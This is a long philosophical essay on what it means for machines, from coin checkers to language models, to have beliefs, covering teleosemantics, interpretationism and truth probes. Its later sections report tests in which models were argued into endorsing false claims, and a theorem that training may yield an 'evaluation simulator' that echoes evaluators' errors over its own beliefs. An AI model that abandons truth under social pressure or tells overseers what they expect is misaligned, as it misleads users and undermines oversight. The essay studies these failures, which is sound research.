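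The coin checker has a comparable history if a factory tested several prototypes and copied the one that accepted the most quarters and the fewest slugs. Some slugs also caused Q in that prototype, but this didn't help it get copied. So Q's function is to respond to quarters, and its responses to the ten slugs are errors. The engineers' wants are among the causes in this history, but the definition only needs to mention which prototype the factory copied and what made the difference. A history like this could also make Kripke's worn gear count as faulty.

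### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet that someone tosses past it. In both cases a signal from its eye sets off the snap. Whether the pellet makes the signal false depends on what the signal means:

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | False | True | True |
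| A lead pellet | False | False | True |

When two properties occur together, selection sometimes acts on only one of them. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls fall through to the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small red ball would also have fallen through. For the frog, however, both properties mattered. Its ancestors' signals responded to small dark moving things, and those ancestors survived because most of those things were food.

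Millikan and Neander resolve this differently. Millikan considers the parts of the frog that use the signal, such as the throat and stomach. They can do what selection favoured them for only if the object is food, so the signal means "food". Neander considers the part that produces the signal, which responds to size, shade and movement whether or not the object is edible, so she favours "small dark moving thing". For the coin checker, Millikan's approach gives "quarter" and Neander's gives something closer to "disc of the right size". Under teleosemantics, Q can therefore be false about a slug only if we prefer Millikan's approach.

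Dennett thinks that when several interpretations of a function are equally good, there is no further fact about which is correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière also play down the worry, because they treat theories of content as scientific theories that have to explain behaviour. This seems reasonable for frogs. If a frog could taste the pellet, spit it out and then ignore pellets, "food" would explain its behaviour better than "small dark moving thing". If it can't do any of this, choosing between the two makes little difference to explaining its behaviour. But teleosemantics then leaves the disjunction problem partly unsolved for simple systems.

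### A coin checker in Panama

Dennett's best-known use of the coin checker was to move it to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, diameter and metal as US quarters. A standard vending machine can't tell them apart, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Suppose that the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picks our checker because it accepts quarter-balboas, and installs it there. Nothing inside it has changed, but different acceptances now count as errors:

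| Object that causes Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| Slug of the right size | Error | Error |

Dennett thought that the checker's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa in Panama would be correct if the franchise holder had chosen the machine for this job. If someone had shipped it there by accident, its first acceptance would mean nothing, although its acceptances would soon acquire a new meaning if people found the machine useful and kept it. A counter showing that it had accepted over a million coins in the United States wouldn't make it any clearer what that first acceptance meant.

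Putnam had argued in 1975 that the same is true of people. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth called Oscar says "water is wet" and his double on Twin Earth says the same. We can suppose that, apart from the water in their bodies, the two men are alike inside in every way that matters. Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. If we secretly moved Oscar to Twin Earth and he pointed at a river and said "that's water", he would be wrong, although his double would be right to say the same thing.

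If Putnam is right, even a complete description of Oscar's interior doesn't determine what his thoughts are about. One reply is that the two men share a "narrow" content, such as "the clear drinkable liquid around here", and that adding facts about their surroundings gives the full content. A definition can then start with the interior, but it still needs the surroundings as a further input. For the coin checker, the narrow content would be something like "disc of the right size", which again is never false about a slug.

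### Original and derived intentionality

When Dennett proposed discussing the coin checker as a simple case of misrepresentation, Fodor told him it was irrelevant. Fodor agreed with John Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because the person who wrote it was thinking of milk, so its intentionality is derived. According to Fodor, Searle and Dretske, a person's thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else. They could accept everything Dennett said about Panama and deny that we can learn anything about minds from it.

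Dennett replied that nothing has original intentionality. In his thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen until 2401 inside a giant robot that has to keep you safe. You can't foresee every danger, so you build the robot to find its own energy, make plans, learn from its mistakes and form alliances with other robots. It might converse as well as a person, but on Fodor's view it still has only derived intentionality, because you built it for your own purposes. Dennett argued that if the robot's intentionality is derived, then ours is derived from natural selection, because Richard Dawkins had described people as machines that evolved to preserve their genes.

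Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that this requires natural selection to explain why we have the traits we have, which some philosophers of biology deny. Sober argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose a woman inherits a useful trait that first appeared in her mother by mutation, while her uncle lacked the trait and died young. Mutation and inheritance explain why she has it, and her uncle's death makes no difference. Neander replies that selection helps explain such traits when it builds them up over many generations. Each round leaves more individuals with the early stages of a complex trait, which makes the next useful mutation more likely to occur in one of them.

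Teleosemantics may not need to settle this dispute, because eliminating rivals can explain why a trait persists in a population even if it doesn't explain why a particular woman has it. A better objection to Dennett is that the robot and the shopping list get their content from somebody's thoughts, whereas natural selection has no thoughts. If human intentionality comes from natural selection, it comes from a process that isn't about anything. We can call such intentionality "derived", but this is the kind of origin that someone looking for a mechanistic definition would hope to find.

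Dennett mainly wanted to deny that there is always a fact about exactly what a thought means. Suppose we moved a man to a planet with animals that look just like horses but aren't. When he sees one, does he falsely believe that it is a horse, or truly believe that it is one of the local animals? Fodor thought there had to be an answer, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thought there might be no more of an answer than there is for a coin checker shipped to Panama by accident.

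### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form an exact copy of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends. It has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics, its states have no functions and its thoughts aren't about anything. If it jumps out of the way of a truck, on this view it doesn't believe that there is a truck. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) says that such theories are controversial because they make present content depend on history.

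Millikan accepts the conclusion. She is proposing a theory of what beliefs are, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, rather than analysing what people mean by "belief", so an imaginary case can't refute it. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory misuses a word. But Swampman is also a counterexample to the idea that we need content to explain behaviour. Anyone predicting whether it would jump would do equally well by treating it as Davidson.

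In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online discussion, one participant says he would attribute meaning to Swampman's thoughts because optimisation for matching the world explains them well, just as wanting to win explains a grandmaster's moves. Another replies that this abandons teleosemantics, since Swampman never went through any optimisation. The reply seems right, because if Swampman only has to behave as though its states had a history of optimisation, then meaning doesn't require that history.

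A less drastic option is to require a shorter history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory for artificial systems. On that theory, learning can give states their functions without millions of years of evolution. Swampman's thoughts would then start to have content soon after it left the swamp, as it learned from its successes and failures. It is still odd that its first jump away from a truck would involve no belief and a similar jump a week later would. But perhaps we shouldn't trust our intuitions about an event that will never happen. McCarthy told Dennett that objects produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have an interesting interpretation in terms of beliefs.

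### Training as selection

Dretske wrote to Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when first built but might acquire it by learning. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is an artefact that learns. It starts with random settings. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting the settings so that it gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. Internally, it works with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

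Such a model seems to be in the position of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word leads only to other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made this comparison about earlier AI systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can still be about things outside language if they carry information about those things and a process of selection has given them the function of carrying it.

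The first condition, that a model's internal states carry information about the world, is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world, so text carries information about it, and a model can learn this from text, just as most of us learned about uranium without being near any. The argument for the second condition, that the states have the function of carrying this information, relies on the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and the training makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that help the model produce accurate answers will tend to survive this training, and they help because they carry information about the facts. Carrying that information is then their function, and when they fail to do it, they misrepresent the facts.

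Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text could be enough in some narrow domains. Researchers trained a small network on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It developed internal states that tracked which pieces were on which squares, and when the researchers changed those states, its predictions changed to suit the altered board. Tracking the board helped it predict moves, so the training may have selected those states because they tracked the board.

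They also accept the Swampman result. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained model, the new model would give the same answers, but its states would at first have no content. An engineer could not find this difference by examining both models' parameters and activations, so on this view he would also need their training records.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of a 2026 blog post about the paper, asked how any of this differs from tuning an ordinary industrial controller until it holds a machine steady. It may not differ much. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind, so they could accept that the controller has such states. Content is therefore not enough to make a state a belief. The state also needs something like the functional role of a belief, which Q lacks.

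Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals, which had to find food and escape danger, whereas language models only have to produce adequate language. He thinks the models borrow their connection to the world from the people who rate their answers. Borrowing isn't disqualifying in itself, since people who rely on experts to identify uranium can still think about it. But the raters create a new disjunction problem. Suppose that most of them wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will prefer answers that agree with them, so training will favour states that track what raters believe over states that track the truth. Where the raters are right, tracking their beliefs can't be told apart from tracking the truth, just as tracking flies can't be told apart from tracking small dark things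 in a frog's pond. So it isn't clear that the states' function is to track facts, and if it is only to track raters' opinions, a false answer about the Great Wall involves no misrepresentation.

The contents might concern language after all. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that assigns a vector to each word, and concludes that the vectors describe the contexts in which the words appear. That is plausible for an algorithm whose success depends only on those contexts. But a chatbot's later training rewards other things, so its states could have different contents even if it started with such vectors.

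*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes determining a system's function from how people use it now instead of how they trained it. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, whatever its training rewarded. The function of an internal part is whatever it does to help with this, even if the company doesn't know about the part. Ancient Roman builders didn't know that minerals in their concrete formed tiny plates that resisted cracking, but forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because the plates made the concrete last in seawater.

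This fits the Panama case well, since the checker's new job determines which acceptances are errors. It also suits engineers, who mostly want to know why a system fails at its present task. But it makes content depend on people's intentions, so it can't be a complete mechanistic definition unless some other theory explains the content of those intentions. It also implies that if one company uses a model to answer factual questions and another uses an identical copy to write fiction, the same internal state could misrepresent the world in the first copy but not in the second.

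## Belief defined by what best predicts behaviour

When a friend leaves home with an umbrella, you can tell that he expects rain without knowing anything about his brain or his evolutionary history. You go by what he does. Interpretationists think that this is enough. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour as rational. On the simplest version, even Davidson's Swampman has beliefs from its first minute. (Davidson was an interpretationist himself, but he thought that a speaker's history mattered too.)

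### Three stances

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do:

- From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- From the design stance, we assume that it works as it should. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its settings, without opening it.
- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

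A chess computer shows why the intentional stance is useful. Predicting its next move from its voltages is hopeless, and predicting it from the program would take a very long time. But if we assume that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen, we can be fairly sure that it will move the queen. *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, says that Dennett thinks we take this stance because it works, and that he sometimes extends it even to a thermostat.

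Dennett told a story to answer the objection that this definition makes belief depend on what is convenient for the person predicting. In the story, a Martian can predict everything people do by calculating how their particles will move, and has never thought of them as having beliefs. A woman answers the phone and tells her husband that he can bring his boss to dinner if he picks up some wine. An Earthling who hears only her side of the call predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the Earthling did it so easily.

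The husband could take a different road or buy the wine in a different shop, and the Earthling's prediction would still be right. In a passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that such patterns hold despite physical variations that might as well be random. The Martian has missed such a pattern, so it must exist whether or not anybody uses it.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) connects the reality of a pattern with how much it lets us shorten a description. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them all takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes with nine mistakes, we can instead state the rule for the stripes and give the location of each mistake. Each location takes about ten bits, so the whole description takes about 90 bits plus a short rule. By this standard, the stripes are real despite the mistakes. If half the dots broke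 the rule, listing the exceptions would take more bits than listing every dot. Similarly, attributing beliefs to someone can summarise his behaviour well even if he sometimes acts oddly.

Dennett accepted that two observers might summarise the same behaviour differently, one with a simpler rule and the other with fewer exceptions, and that neither need be wrong. So under his definition, a belief doesn't always have a single content. The length of a description also depends on the language we write it in, so Kripke's complaint that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity applies here too.

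### Why the design stance is enough for the coin checker

Anyone who knows how the coin checker works, and knows an object's weight and diameter, can predict what the checker will do, including that it will accept the ten slugs. If we suppose instead that the checker wants quarters and believes whatever is true about the object, we get those ten cases wrong. We could correct the mistake by adding that slugs of a certain size fool it, but we would be learning that from its design, so attributing beliefs to the checker would add nothing to the prediction.

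Interpretationists can deny that very simple machines have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that Dennett responds to worries about thermometers by saying that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does.

Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought Dennett should have made this stricter. His "unity condition" allows us to attribute beliefs and desires only when they unify behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature's only way of getting food is to wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule describes the behaviour fully, so we have no reason to say that it thinks there is food nearby. But if an animal stalks, digs, climbs and waits in response to many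 different sights and smells, and these episodes have in common only that the animal does something likely to bring it food, we need the idea of getting food to describe them together.

Bennett also allows for false beliefs. The animal's surroundings need only resemble ones in which the action would bring it food, so an animal that digs in the wrong place can still have a belief.

The coin checker is like the sea creature, since one rule about weight and diameter covers every coin it accepts. A machine that weighed some coins, photographed others and asked for a second coin when unsure would be a better candidate for having beliefs. The signs it relied on might have nothing in common except that they usually indicated a quarter.

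The unity condition also helps determine the content of mental states. When a monkey's warning cry sends its companions up a tree, the monkey may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may just want them up the tree. If it also cries when they could only use the information in some other way, such as by hiding, then wanting them up a tree no longer explains all the cries, and it becomes reasonable to attribute the more complicated desire.

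We can keep mental terms out of the design stance by defining a design as an account of what each part does and how it contributes to what the whole machine does, without mentioning what an engineer intended.

### Davidson on rationality

Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about how we could interpret a stranger whose language we didn't know. We would have to work out what his words mean and what he believes at the same time, because what he says depends on both. Davidson's example involves two people who speak the same language. You and a friend see a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken it for a yawl, whose rear mast is in a slightly different place. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

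You choose the second interpretation because it makes your friend more sensible. Davidson thought we have to do this, at least up to a point. If we interpreted someone as believing mostly absurd and contradictory things, we would have no good reason to think we had identified their beliefs. Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet on whether rabbits were birds, and swore when he heard that they weren't. We would need to know a lot more about the man to be convinced that he had really believed rabbits were birds.

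Physicists can explain a planet's movements without treating them as rational, which may be why Davidson thought that nothing in physical theory corresponds to rationality. A mechanistic definition could still include his rationality requirement if someone stated it in computational terms. But people aren't perfectly rational, so whoever wrote the definition would also have to specify how much irrationality it allows.

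### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the question into an experiment. If a language model has a degree of belief about something, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, then that one number should help us predict its answers to many different questions about the patient. They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

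- Kidney disease. The model reads a patient's details, taken from a US health survey, and considers whether to screen for chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf. This is a party game in which some players secretly play werewolves and the others try to identify them. The model reads a transcript from one player's point of view and considers whether another player is a werewolf.
- Social science. The model reads about two conditions in a survey experiment and considers which produced the higher average result.

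For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model sixteen questions separately. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, a choice between ranges or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also asked for decisions, but specified the stakes in one of three ways. For example, the prompt could tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless screening, or to consider a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

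These are equivalent. If the probability is p, the expected gain from the bet is 9p points and the expected loss is 1 − p, so the bet is worth taking when p is above 1/10. Each of the three framings came in four versions, with thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

Let zᵢ be the model's degree of belief in case i, between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no question j, Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of a yes is given by:

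logit Pr(yes to question j in case i) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(zᵢ), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and βⱼ determines how sharply its answers change around that point. The table shows two invented models that both have a threshold of 10 per cent:

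| Degree of belief (z) | Chance of yes if β = 1 | Chance of yes if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |

Nobody observes z directly. Smolin and Wilder estimate it from a model's answers and fix its scale by assuming that the model's reported probability equals z on average.

The test is meaningful only if the formula is simple. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if we could decode it however we liked, much as a flexible enough translation lets any network match any algorithm. They require a formula in which a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely and, once we know z, a model's answer to one question doesn't help us predict its answer to another.

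The researchers fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. In one test, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. In another, they used the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. One measure of accuracy was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. For the strongest models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. The scores for weaker models were much lower.

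For the strongest models, the formula also predicted well on a framing and a domain that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit it. The probability the model reported captured over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to answer yes when the prompt described the choice as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same. Using two numbers per case instead of one hardly improved the predictions.

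This is good evidence that "degree of belief" is a useful description of how strong models behave in simple decisions. Smolin and Wilder claim little more than that. They say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also say models may form beliefs very differently from people. They tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, and don't try to settle whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

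A sceptic could also point out that an ordinary program would pass. Suppose a hospital's software calculates a risk score from each patient's details and compares it with whatever threshold the user specifies. That one number would predict all its answers perfectly, but we could predict them just as well from the software's design, as with the coin checker. Nobody can yet predict a large language model's answers from its design. If researchers learned to, it would be strange to conclude that the model no longer had beliefs. Bennett's unity condition avoids that conclusion, because a complete account of the mechanism might still not show what the different behaviours had in common.

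### Whether language models keep their core beliefs

People keep some beliefs even after losing an argument about them. If a philosopher argued that two plus two might be five, and you couldn't find the flaw, you would assume there was one. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether language models do the same. They chose five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. For each one, they confirmed that a model rejected the statement, then tried to change its answer over a long conversation.

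Sokol and colleagues used four kinds of pressure and offered no evidence for the false statement. In some prompts, they told the model that it only repeats its training data and so doesn't really know anything. In others, they appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user. They also exploited whatever the model had already conceded, and criticised how it argued. They counted the model as having given in if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

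Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five conversations for each model and statement. Every model could be made to give in. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and explained what was wrong with them, but gave in to arguments about whether they could know anything. The researchers conclude that the models held out only as long as they had a good reply, which isn't how people treat their most basic beliefs.

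The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, because one failure in five conversations was enough to count. Sokol and colleagues also didn't try the same conversations on people, some of whom might say that the Earth is flat just to end the discussion. A bigger difficulty is that a model may say something without believing it. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded answers in which a model was openly pretending, but accept that some models may have been playing along without saying so.

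Smolin and Wilder's approach suggests a way to check whether a model that has agreed that the Earth is flat believes it. We could ask it to plan a flight from Chile to Australia, or to bet on when a ship will disappear over the horizon. If it still answered as if the Earth were round, we would predict its behaviour better by supposing that it was humouring the user. One model went on to describe a flat Earth in some detail, with ships that recede without sinking below the horizon. We would expect this whether it had changed its mind or was telling a story.

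### What holds the belief

Sokol and colleagues didn't alter the models themselves, so in a fresh conversation the same model would presumably reject the flat Earth again. Anything that came to believe the Earth is flat therefore lasted only as long as the conversation. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, a particular set of trained parameters, from an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation.

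They compared the two by having models reason about a case before answering. For each of 30 cases per domain, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and was asked for a probability five times after each. Answers that followed the same reasoning were closer together, even though all the answers about a case came from the same model with the same information. Typically, about half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

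So an instance can have a belief that other instances of the same model don't share. But Smolin and Wilder could usually still make useful predictions about one instance from another's answers, as we would expect if training had given the instances much in common. They ran this test on only two models, neither of them among the strongest.

Smolin and Wilder also mention a third candidate, the model while it plays a character, though they didn't test it. Suppose a user asks a model to speak as a medieval doctor, and it recommends bleeding for a fever. We could best predict its next answer by supposing the doctor believes in the four humours. But if the user stops the role-play and says his own child has a fever, we would expect modern advice. It seems reasonable to say the model or the instance believes modern medicine and is playing a character who doesn't. This depends on the model being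 able to leave the role when something important is at stake. If it always stayed in character, the instance would be hard to distinguish from the doctor.

Sometimes the believer is a larger system that includes a model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a file that records its observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited the other residents. It would probably have carried on organising the party if the programmers had replaced the language model with a similar one and kept the file, but it would have forgotten the party if they had kept the model and deleted the file. So the belief that there would be a party seems to have belonged to the whole agent.

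For an interpretationist, these answers can all be right. We attribute each belief to the unit where it helps us predict the most behaviour. That unit may be the model for "Paris is in France" and a single instance for "Jamie is probably the werewolf". A definition of belief for language models therefore has to specify which unit it applies to, which McCarthy's formula for machine M left open.

### The same behaviour with different beliefs

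Because people act on beliefs and desires together, different combinations of the two can often explain the same actions. Suppose one doctor thinks a patient has a 10 per cent chance of kidney disease, and that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless screening. A second doctor puts the chance at 50 per cent and thinks the two errors are equally bad. Both are undecided about whether to screen the patient. If the second doctor's odds are nine times the first's for every patient, the two doctors will screen the same patients.

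We could tell them apart by asking them for probabilities, if they answer sincerely, or by offering them bets, if we assume that they value a point equally whether or not the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder do both, but they have to assume that models generally report their beliefs. Further behaviour helps only if we assume something about what the person or machine wants.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result about this in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a goal R together with a planner p, which is a rule for turning goals into behaviour. If the agent's behaviour is π, then p(R) = π. The problem is to work out p and R when we can observe only π. For any behaviour and any goal, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that goal. Take a strong chess player:

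- She may want to win and choose the moves that best serve her goal.
- She may want to lose and choose the moves that worst serve her goal.
- She may have no goal and just follow a fixed rule that happens to produce these moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones. These are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The explanation we would accept for a person is probably more complicated, since it has to describe both his goals and the particular ways he fails to pursue them.

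Their theorem is about goals, but it matters just as much for beliefs, because a planner includes whatever the agent believes. If we assume, as Davidson required, that the chess player is fairly rational, we can rule out the second and third explanations, but we can't infer that assumption from the behaviour. A mechanistic definition can include it as a mathematical rule, as Smolin and Wilder did, but the rule would then need its own defence.

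Only behaviour counts on this approach, even with a rule of rationality, so Block's lookup machine would have all the beliefs of the person it imitates.

### Reporting a belief or pleasing the judge

An AI system may come to know things that its developers can't check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers could train such a system to report what it knows. They called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem precisely and gives a definition of an honest answer.

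They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, some are an agent's decisions and some are the rewards it gets. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can observe that variable when it decides. In one example, an AI weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it. The developers therefore can't directly reward a correct answer, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

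Friedl and colleagues represent what an agent believes as a second diagram, its subjective causal model, which may differ from the true one. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y, and o is everything it observes. Its answer y is honest if, for every possible value y′:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o)

These are the probabilities in the agent's own model, so an honest answer is the one the agent considers most likely, and it can still be false. For example, a football referee might ignore his assistants' accurate reports because he wrongly believes they were bribed. If he then mistakenly calls a player offside, he is still being honest. Similarly, someone who knew our coin checker's record, and whose only information about the current coin was that the checker was in state Q, would honestly say the coin was a quarter even if it was a slug.

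Developers can't usually see an agent's subjective model, so they might reward true answers and hope that the agent learns to be honest. But they can only reward answers that they believe are true. Suppose engineers train an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct. They choose fairly simple code, and every label they give during training is right. Two very different agents would get perfect marks:

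| | Code like the training examples | Code with a bug the engineers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | Right answer | "Incorrect" |
| Agent that predicts the engineers' verdict | Right answer | "Correct" |

Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training is indifferent between agents that perform equally well, then it may produce the simulator. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the training could produce either. The proof goes roughly like this:

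1. In training, the true answer and the evaluator's answer are always the same. So the best behaviour for an agent that aims at the truth is also the best behaviour for one that aims to agree with the evaluator.
2. There is a capable agent that aims to agree with the evaluator in every situation. By step 1, it gets perfect marks in training.
3. The training can't distinguish it from an honest agent, so it may be the one that comes out.
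4. Outside training, the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes, and there the simulator repeats the mistake although its own model implies a different answer.

The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a simulator, or how likely that is. Honest agents may be easier for a network to learn. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is a simulator. This result seems more worrying in practice, because human evaluators do make predictable mistakes.

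Both results concern what developers can conclude from the behaviour they have seen, so they don't refute a behavioural definition of belief that covers everything a system would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote such a definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a complete set of such dispositions, with a policy for every possible change to its environment. The honest agent and the simulator have different dispositions from the start, even if nobody shows them code that would reveal the difference.

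Dispositions can also distinguish the simulator from an agent that believes the faulty code is correct. If we replaced the engineers with better ones who would spot the bug, and told both agents about the change, only the simulator would change its answer.

We can't run every such test, though. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent which adapts well enough to every change must have learned a close approximation of how its environment works. As Friedl and colleagues note, the theorem assumes that we already know the agent's goal, so it doesn't let us infer a system's beliefs from its dispositions alone. We don't know the simulator's goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer it from behaviour.

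An online post, *grokking the intentional stance*, considers requiring that the beliefs we attribute to a system both fit the behaviour we have already seen and predict its behaviour in new situations. It argues that we would then want a description that matches the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which would require further assumptions about how the system works inside. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only training that depends on an agent's behaviour. Developers who could read the agent's subjective model from its internal activity might be able to tell whether the agent was honest.

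## Finding beliefs inside a trained network

Developers who want to read a system's beliefs from its internal activity need to know what to look for. Fodor proposed an answer for human beliefs in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued that people think in an inner code that has words and grammar, much as English does. On his view, someone who believes that it is raining has a sentence in this code that means "it is raining" and treats it as true, for example by drawing conclusions from it and picking up an umbrella. Someone who hopes that it is raining has the same sentence but uses it differently.

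The representational view is more general. It holds that a belief requires an internal item with content, but the item needn't resemble a sentence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the item the vehicle and distinguish it from its content. In a neural network, the vehicle could be one artificial neuron or a pattern of activity across thousands. A theory of content, such as teleosemantics, would then be needed to explain why the vehicle has the content it does.

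Dennett objected that a good description of what a system believes may not correspond to any item inside it. He had heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was fair, but no part of the program contained that rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together. A defender of the representational view can call this a habit rather than a belief, which seems reasonable if the tendency affects only how the program moves its queen.

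People have beliefs they aren't thinking about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a sleeping person who still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, beliefs of this kind would be in the weights, the values set during training, while beliefs active at a given moment would be in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

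Part of a system can carry information that the system doesn't use. Suppose the coin checker has a lamp that lights whenever the machine enters Q. The lamp carries as much information about quarters as Q does, but removing the bulb doesn't change which objects the machine accepts, while blocking Q stops it from accepting anything. On the representational view, Q might therefore be a belief, but the lamp couldn't be.

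### How a probe works

Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a simple classifier that takes some of a language model's activations as input and never sees the text. They can build one for truth like this:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, or stage of processing. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each statement.
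3. Find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that make the formula below give high values for the true statements and low values for the false ones.
4. Test the formula on statements about a different topic.

Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there are only two activations, their weights are 2 and −1, and b is zero. A statement with activations 1.5 and 1 would give w·h = 2 and a probability of 88 per cent. A statement with activations 0.5 and 3 would give w·h = −2 and a probability of 12 per cent. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers talk about finding a "truth direction".

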